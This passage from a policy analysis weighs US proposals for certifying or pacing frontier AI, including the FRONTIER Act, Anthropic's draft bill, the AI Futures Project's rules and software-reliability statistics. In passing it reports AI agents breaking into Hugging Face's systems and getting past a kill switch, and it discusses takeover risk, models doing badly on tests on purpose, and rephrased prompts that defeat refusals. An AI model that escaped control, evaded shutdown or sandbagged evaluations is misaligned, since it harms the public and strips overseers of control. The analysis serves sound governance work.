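It also fits the Trump administration, which publicly rejects licensing. Castro reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke in 2026 of requiring AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". According to a Hoover Institution paper, Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI, and the order he signed in June rules out mandatory licensing. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Trump wrote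 in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Yet his officials had already kept Fable off the market. Critics who agree on little else describe the result as licensing in practice, among them Londoño and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would start from the opposite default, which he calls "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using narrower laws to deal with particular abuses. Developers could therefore proceed when the evidence is inconclusive. But the exception for concrete threats may now cover a good deal of frontier AI, since Castro calls worries about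 cyberattacks legitimate and Ball says the same of wider fears of catastrophe. Both still oppose making developers wait for government permission. A certification bill could at least meet their demand for candour by stating what happens if no model passes, such as whether the halt continues or Congress has to vote again after a fixed time.

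## The view that approval and a pause can be kept apart

Some supporters of a certification law expect most models to pass, so the law would stop only the dangerous exceptions. Others want AI to progress more slowly, but think governments should set the pace openly rather than let compliance costs determine it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the first argument in June 2026 and the second in September. By November he wanted a law that would both stop dangerous models and openly set the pace of progress.

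### A gate that most models would pass

Amodei's June essay, which Anthropic published alongside a draft bill, compares frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. All are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly made. Under his proposal, every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be tested by outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which is included because it could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency like the FAA or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release only because of those four risks. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism, which Castro fears pre-approval could bring.

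This is looser than aviation's rule. An aircraft can't carry passengers until the regulator is satisfied, whereas Amodei would let the government block a model if it determines that the risks are unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, the model could apparently go on sale. That is closer to American drug law before 1962, when a drug could be sold unless the FDA objected, and it is the main reason to expect most models to pass. But he also writes that models should have to "meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer bears some of the burden of proof. He doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable, so nobody can tell from the essay how many models would fail.

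Amodei expects that stricter rules will be needed later, perhaps soon. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. He didn't want to write rules for such systems in June because he thinks policy should deal with dangers as they emerge, while laying the groundwork to respond faster to new ones. Russell would instead set the limit on extinction risk first.

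A 2024 schematic shows how a stricter approval process might work by adapting the FAA's type certification stage by stage. Before training a model above a compute threshold, a developer would need the regulator's authorisation, based on the model's details, a timetable, forecasts of its capabilities and proof that agreed security measures were in place. While the model trained under supervision, the developer and regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would get a "deployment card" stating how companies may use it and what safety measures must continue.

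Most of these stages have a counterpart in aviation, but the training authorisation is closer to a permit to build a nuclear reactor. According to the schematic, current tests can't yet show with confidence that a model meets such requirements, and better ones are needed before anybody uses the process. The process is therefore meant for future use, and adopting it now could cause the halt that its supporters want to avoid.

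### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reach a similar conclusion by studying drug approval. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto over the company's next step, based on the test results. They note that most of the cost comes from the tests, not the decision. If that held for AI, a regulator could limit the delay by choosing quick tests, though quick tests might prove little.

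One feature of drug regulation does carry over. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers also depend on early sales of each new model, so they would have much the same incentive.

Other features of drug approval fit AI poorly. An approved drug is the same molecule for every patient, but companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. A failed drug on a shelf hurts no one, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and run it. Drug regulators also know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it happens, while AI testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to how bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall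 in house prices.

Supervision after approval is hard too, even for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies five years later. With a lenient gate like Amodei's, regulators would depend heavily on catching problems after approval if most models pass.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could probably detect an unreported run. High costs may also keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Testers could get deeper access to models, and regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules. The 2024 schematic already includes some of these fixes, such as supervised training and security checks. It does less about modified models, because a threshold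 based on training compute can miss a change that uses little compute but makes an existing model more dangerous.

A gate that most models can pass is therefore possible now, but it can't provide aviation-grade assurance. It can show whether a model gives substantial help with known kinds of attack, which is much less than showing the model is safe.

### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees signed, from every US frontier company. The signatories ask the government to support international work on the tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI that builds AI. The letter does not call for anyone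 to slow down yet, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic could both publicly support it. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for the slowdown itself. He thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two of alignment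 research now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This sounds like certification, but he also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. Evaluators with employee-like access would check that each company was keeping its promises. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing on such limits by themselves.

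The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more specific. The group, which forecasts AI development, proposes four rules that the US could impose on its own companies:

| Rule | What a company would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | It could stockpile data for later, and staff could still make models cheaper to run |
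| Minimum shares of computing power | Spend, for example, 70% on outside customers and 25% on published safety research | Most of the time gained comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Older models only | Use AI in its research only if the model finished training, say, nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep existential risk below, for example, 1% a month | Assessors must estimate the risk, and companies will put pressure on them |

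The group would start with the simplest rule and work towards the hardest, choosing only one of the two in the middle. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The requirement to publish safety research solves this problem, because a company that used its safety share to build better models would have to give the results to its competitors.

The AI Futures Project thinks the risk ceiling would be best if the government could run it well. Under this ceiling, outside assessors would judge each company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That process is very close to an approval gate, so the best version of deliberate pacing needs much of what certification needs.

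The ceiling is far looser than anything in aviation, as the group admits. In its example, full-speed development from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Safety cases might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the combined risk would be

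1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

A single company would run a risk of about 11% a year, roughly 11 million times the looser of Russell's two limits for extinction. The group starts from the lowest risk it thinks the US could achieve alone, while Russell starts from the risk the public should have to tolerate.

### What a stated limit adds

Suppose Congress wanted to slow progress on Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to 7. It could write an explicit limit of 7 points a year into law, have auditors measure new models, and tighten the limits on computing power if progress exceeded that limit.

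Certification could produce the same rate only by luck, because the rate would depend on how long building and review took, not on a choice by Congress. Assume again that a new generation adds 7 points and takes six months to build, and that developers must wait for approval before starting the next. To match the rate, each review would have to take exactly six months. If reviews took three months, progress would be about 9.3 points a year, and if a backlog stretched them to eighteen months, it would be 3.5. Even if reviews stayed at six months, progress would rise to about 9.3 points a year once AI had cut building time from six months to three.

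An explicit limit could miss its target too, for instance if companies trained their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this. But because the target would be explicit, people could tell that the rule was missing it.

A stated limit is also easier to negotiate. One government can offer to cap its companies' computing power if another does the same, and inspectors can then check how each side uses its chips. A deal about how quickly each country approves AI systems would be much harder to make. Limits on computing power would also apply to all frontier companies equally, whereas officials who disliked a company could find fault with its safety case.

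But checking requires access. A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that the access Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to constrain training. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right of entry. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have already given less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

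The ability to lift a limit quickly matters mainly because of China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Its plan relies on the US speeding up again if China gets close. A government could raise a cap overnight, but it could not complete a year's worth of safety evidence that quickly. It could waive certification, but would then lose the assurance that certification was meant to provide. Lifting a cap is also risky, because computing power held back during a long international slowdown could cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

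Proposals for explicit limits are clearer about when to slow down than about when to end the slowdown. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and shift resources elsewhere only after developers crossed one. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". If a certification standard served as that bar, a pause would end once the standard was written, and would continue indefinitely if nobody could write it.

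### Whether an open slowdown could win support

The usual reply is that politicians who would never vote to slow AI down might vote to make it safe. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that in June Amodei listed pre-release testing among the policies with "common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". The reaction to his September essay partly supports this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI. Yet the White House soon reached an accord with AI companies that, by Amodei's account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

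But that accord is voluntary, and Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. The accord shows that some politicians will support oversight the companies accept, but not that they would support an approval requirement that could stop a release. Support won by promising that safety rules would not slow AI might also disappear once they did, whereas legislators who had voted openly for a slower pace would at least have expected the delay. Waiting for wider support is risky too. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a backlash could bring poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

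Time may be as scarce as support. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing almost immediately. One of its readers answered that no existing statute clearly allows this, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another noted that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. Whichever reader is right, the objection about delay applies at least as strongly to certification, which needs both a statute and a workable standard.

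By November, Amodei had stopped treating required approval and a limit on the pace of development as alternatives. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he now wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Even if they did nothing useful during the wait, a six-month generation would take eight or nine months, and progress would fall from 14 points a year to between 9 and 11. The real effect would probably be smaller because they could keep working with older models. The rule would therefore set a defined wait and cause a modest slowdown, but a qualified agency could extend the wait indefinitely unless the law capped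 extensions or specified what evidence would end them.

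## What bills and draft laws would require of frontier developers

None of the main AI bills in Congress would make developers prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework that would, but she has not introduced it as a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the most advanced systems. The leading bipartisan bill would let developers release models without approval and give the government some power to stop them afterwards.

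### From licences to test reports

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. That September Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, proposed that an independent body license companies that build advanced general-purpose models. A company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting harm. Their proposal was closer to licensing an airline than to certifying an aircraft, because the body would mainly judge the company's practices.

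Two years later the same senators introduced a weaker bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply whatever the department needed for it. That might include a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

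The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as barring deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria". The department would send the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could apparently release the model however serious those risks were.

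The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), still called this "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation. That prediction seems too confident. The department would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including certification procedures and licensing requirements, but Congress would need to pass a second law to adopt it. Congress has shown little interest in the current bill. The Senate referred it to a committee on the day of its introduction, and *S. 2938*, on the bill tracker Legisletter, showed no further action by June 2026.

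### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the leading bipartisan bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to the House in July. It also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who releases such a model would have to publish a report on its risks by the day of release. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to write a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did.

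If those three-year totals exceed $5 billion and $10 billion, the company must also keep a licensed assessor, who reports on its safeguards at least every six months. Because the totals cover three years, a company could qualify with revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. A $50 million assessment would cost that company 3% of a year's revenue, compared with 1% if the $5 billion threshold were annual.

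The closest thing to an approval requirement is a registration rule. A large developer may not train, release or run a frontier model until it has filed a statement and paid a fee, but the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts.

The assessor has to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles Hinton's test of doing more good than harm, and it could be stricter than it sounds. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits a year. On the earlier estimate that extinction would cost $96 quadrillion, the model would fail if its annual chance of causing extinction exceeded

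10 billion ÷ 96 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 9.6 million.

This limit is only about ten times looser than the less strict of Russell's two, and it is hard to see how an assessor could show that any model met it. If the benefits were $1 trillion, the limit would be one in 96,000.

However, failing the assessment has few consequences. The bill sets fines for refusing the assessor access or missing a report, but not for a bad assessment. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor has another seven to say whether the response is adequate. If it isn't, the developer can generally keep selling the model unless the danger is imminent.

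The safety frameworks could make the bill's requirements stricter. A developer that broke its own framework would risk fines of up to $1 million a day and a court injunction, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. If the department required every framework to forbid the release of models that an assessor had not accepted, the bill would start to work like certification. Developers would probably sue, arguing that Congress had not authorised such a requirement.

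Assessors would have reasons to be too lenient and reasons to be too strict. They depend on developers to hire them, which encourages leniency. But an assessor must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. An assessor worried about its licence would therefore recommend a lot of fixes.

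The Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order to suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and come from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping control.

"Imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read the bill more narrowly.

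A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. These orders also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so an order could delay the next generation as well as the current one.

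### What the companies proposed

OpenAI's position has changed considerably since Altman's 2023 testimony. Its 2026 federal framework includes an outside evaluator that cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what the framework needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

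Anthropic's proposals have changed more than once. Four months after Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk before the model could be suspended. The thresholds were again 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal official could suspend the model.

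The draft may cover more models than the House bill. It is based on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the House threshold. It would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

Safety advocates complained that evaluators would need no licence under the draft and could certify themselves, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. But he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. His main point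 was that the FRONTIER Act is stronger, which is true of its provisions on both assessors and the power to stop a model.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrode state laws. Amodei's outline of 30 November addressed much of the remaining criticism. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, states could set stricter rules, and companies would stay liable for harm even if they had complied. The power to block training or use would apply when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

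### An approval gate and a ban

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to aviation certification because the developer would bear the burden of proof, as an aircraft maker does. Under the framework she released on 1 October 2026, developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk AI systems in isolated government testing facilities and win federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

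Her framework also includes many requirements that aviation law does not. Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and the company would need reapproval every ten years. The company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and its board would need a union representative. Legislators who wanted only the safety tests would have to accept these other requirements or write their own bill.

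Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Because the bill orders this pause explicitly, the pause would not be de facto.

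The bill's ban on superintelligence could cover models that already exist, depending on how many of the definition's criteria a system has to meet. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Perhaps no current model meets all of them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the ban would cover existing models if one criterion is enough. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that another OpenAI agent got past a kill switch, and that Sanders proposes a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence.

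Here are the five proposals side by side:

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Jayapal's charter framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for large companies | Very large models from the largest developers | Superintelligence; for the pause, advanced AI | High-risk systems |
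| Stage | Release | Training, internal use, release | Release and use | Development and release | Release |
| Burden of proof | None; developer supplies information | Government | Government | None; the ban applies anyway | Developer |
| Standard | No pass mark | For assessors, benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for orders, imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | No safety standard lifts the ban | Safety demonstrated in government tests |
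| Who can block | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The law itself | Federal authority |
| Time limit | None for testing | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | Pause ends once an agency exists | Company charter needs reapproval every 10 years |
| If the reviewer is late | Unclear | Model stays available, or the order lapses | Model stays available | Pause continues | Model waits |
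| Status | In committee in June 2026 | Introduced; Trahan is revising it | Private draft | Introduced | Not introduced |

### One model under two bills

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and finishes on 1 March. The company's tests don't show whether the model would seriously help someone trying to shut down a power grid.

Suppose that on 15 March a company gives the Department of Energy the model weights and training data it requested under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, and the department finishes testing on 1 September. If taking part in the programme means joining and answering requests, the company can release the model on 15 March. If it means completing the tests, the company must wait until 1 September. Other companies could wait longer, because the bill gives the department no deadline.

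It is unclear from the text which reading is right. Under the stricter one, a company that released the model on 15 March anyway would owe at least $1 million a day for 170 days. The $170 million total is less than 1% of its annual revenue, but the bill sets no maximum, so the fine might be much higher.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company publishes its risk report and releases the model on 1 March. Later that month its assessor decides that the safeguards fail in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and tells the Secretary within 72 hours, as the bill requires. The Secretary suspends the model on 1 April. The company asks for a hearing that day, so the Secretary has until 1 May to rule.

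If the evidence is still inconclusive and the Secretary rules for the company on 1 May, the order lapses by 8 May. If the Secretary never rules, it lapses on 16 May, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. If the Secretary rules against the company and issues a final order on 1 May, the model stays off the market until 30 July, or longer if the Secretary renews the order. Under Jayapal's framework, the same inconclusive evidence would have kept the model from going on sale.

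The FRONTIER Act allows a hold of up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, without a renewal. If every new model were held that long before work on its successor could start, a six-month generation would take over ten months, and progress on Epoch AI's index would fall from 14 points a year to about 8. That would be a severe slowdown, but the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk each time.

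### What happens when the reviewer is late

If a reviewer misses a deadline, a law can either make the model wait or let the developer release it. In the earlier example, three assessors fell about three models further behind each year. If the law made models wait for approval, this shortage of assessors would delay releases. If it let them go ahead after the deadline, about three models a year would be released without a finished review, and some of them could be dangerous.

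The FRONTIER Act consistently favours letting developers proceed. Even the duty to hire an assessor would start only one year after the Commerce Department licensed the first assessor able to take on work, and it would never start if the department licensed no one. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it took all 180, assessments might not be compulsory until at least 18 months after the bill became law.

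Deadlines can also make reviews worse. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Still, an official who has run out of time may be tempted to approve or refuse a product without finishing the review.

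Anyone who wants certification without an accidental pause therefore has to decide what happens if a review misses its deadline. A law could let the developer release the model to a limited group of customers while the review continues. This would reduce both the harm from delay and the harm from a bad model, but it would do little about dangers from the developer's internal use of the model.

### What the government can already do

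President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing and relies on voluntary review. Developers can therefore release a model without a review, and a slow review delays only developers who choose to wait for it. But an executive order directs federal agencies and can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law. A later president could also revoke the order.

The order also left the administration other ways to hold back a model. That same month, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable. LawAI, Bullock's institute, said this abruptly created "a de facto licensing regime". The FRONTIER Act would allow the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. An official could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as keeping American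 technology away from China.

Some states have their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). California's governor vetoed a stricter 2024 bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York dropped a similar prohibition from RAISE. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the heaviest approaches failed and more moderate ones became law.

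### What could become law

Congress has little time left to pass the current bills. Any still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won the midterm elections and will then control both chambers, which should help bills that the Republican majority left in committee.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The House bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. Her new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, but none of these changes would make a developer wait for approval.

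Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It may be the bipartisan Senate bill that Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected as early as mid-September. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, reports second-hand that disagreements with Anthropic later put the senators' agreement on hold. In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

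Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate, so even if the Democrats were united, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill that Anthropic and OpenAI supported might win those votes or Trump's signature, but one that made every frontier model wait for approval probably wouldn't become law while he is president.

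## Whether any frontier model could meet an aviation-grade standard

An aviation-grade standard would keep a model off the market if its developer could not prove it safe, which none of the leading bills would do. If no developer could produce the evidence, frontier AI would halt however much the companies spent. Whether any developer could depends largely on what evidence is required. A legislator might want proof that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion hours, the development records that aircraft software needs, or a safety case.

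### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of p times per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). Testers who see no failures would like to conclude that the true rate is below p, but they might just have been lucky. To be 95% confident, they need a test so long that a system with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

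e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3/p.

The earlier figure of 3,000 patients for a drug trial comes from the same rule. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one test unit. If the system fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and strictly should start the test again.

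In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways around this. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, a system that just met a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights would take an average of 114 years to produce its first failure. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, it would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

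A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Nobody can run such an experiment long enough to show that shared failures are rare enough to meet an aviation-grade standard.

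Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what an observer should believe after a perfect test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a one in a million chance of lasting a billion. Anyone who is confident after such a short test that the system will last a billion hours must have been nearly as confident before the test.

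That confidence could come from the developer's record, but records are usually too short. If a method has produced n systems and all were safe, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2) by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a one in 12 chance of being unsafe. This assumes that the eleventh resembles the first ten, which is doubtful when each generation is meant to do things the last one couldn't.

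### Why a hundred million users don't solve the problem

Unlike those engineers, frontier developers have an enormous number of users. If 100 million people each use a model for an hour a day, they accumulate three billion hours of use in a month. At that rate, a company could apparently gather the proof it needs within thirty days of releasing a model.

Testing a model on real users would make the public the test subjects before anyone had approved it. Developers could simulate the users instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But it would still be uncertain whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marks the answers could recognise a failure. An aircraft elevator that moves the wrong way is easy to spot, but a subtle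 flaw that a model has planted in someone's code, or useful advice to someone building a weapon, might not be discovered for years.

Adding up hours across users also treats each hour as an independent trial, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so whatever makes one copy fail can make them all fail. If the trigger is a date, a news event or a new kind of website, a month of use by 100 million people is little better as a test for it than a month of use by one person. When the trigger arrives, the copies may all fail on the same day.

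The hours also have to resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability result from one environment to another. An airliner's environment changes slowly, but people connect AI models to new tools every week. A model that has answered questions safely for a billion hours may never have run a company's servers unsupervised for three days.

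Attackers are an even bigger problem because they search for inputs that fail. Suppose a model complies with one in 10,000 randomly worded requests for help with a weapon. Someone who uses a program to try 10,000 wordings has a 63% chance of success, and can then share the wording that worked. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format switched leading models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. The statistical tool Levy and Perl propose for certifying AI assumes that failures are random, and they say it does not measure resistance to attack.

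Even a model that met the aviation figure might not be safe enough. At 100 million hours of use a day, one catastrophic failure per billion hours means one every ten days. A regulator would therefore have to limit the total risk from all copies, as Russell does with his limits for extinction. By the 3/p rule, confirming his looser limit by testing would take 300 million years of worldwide AI use without human extinction.

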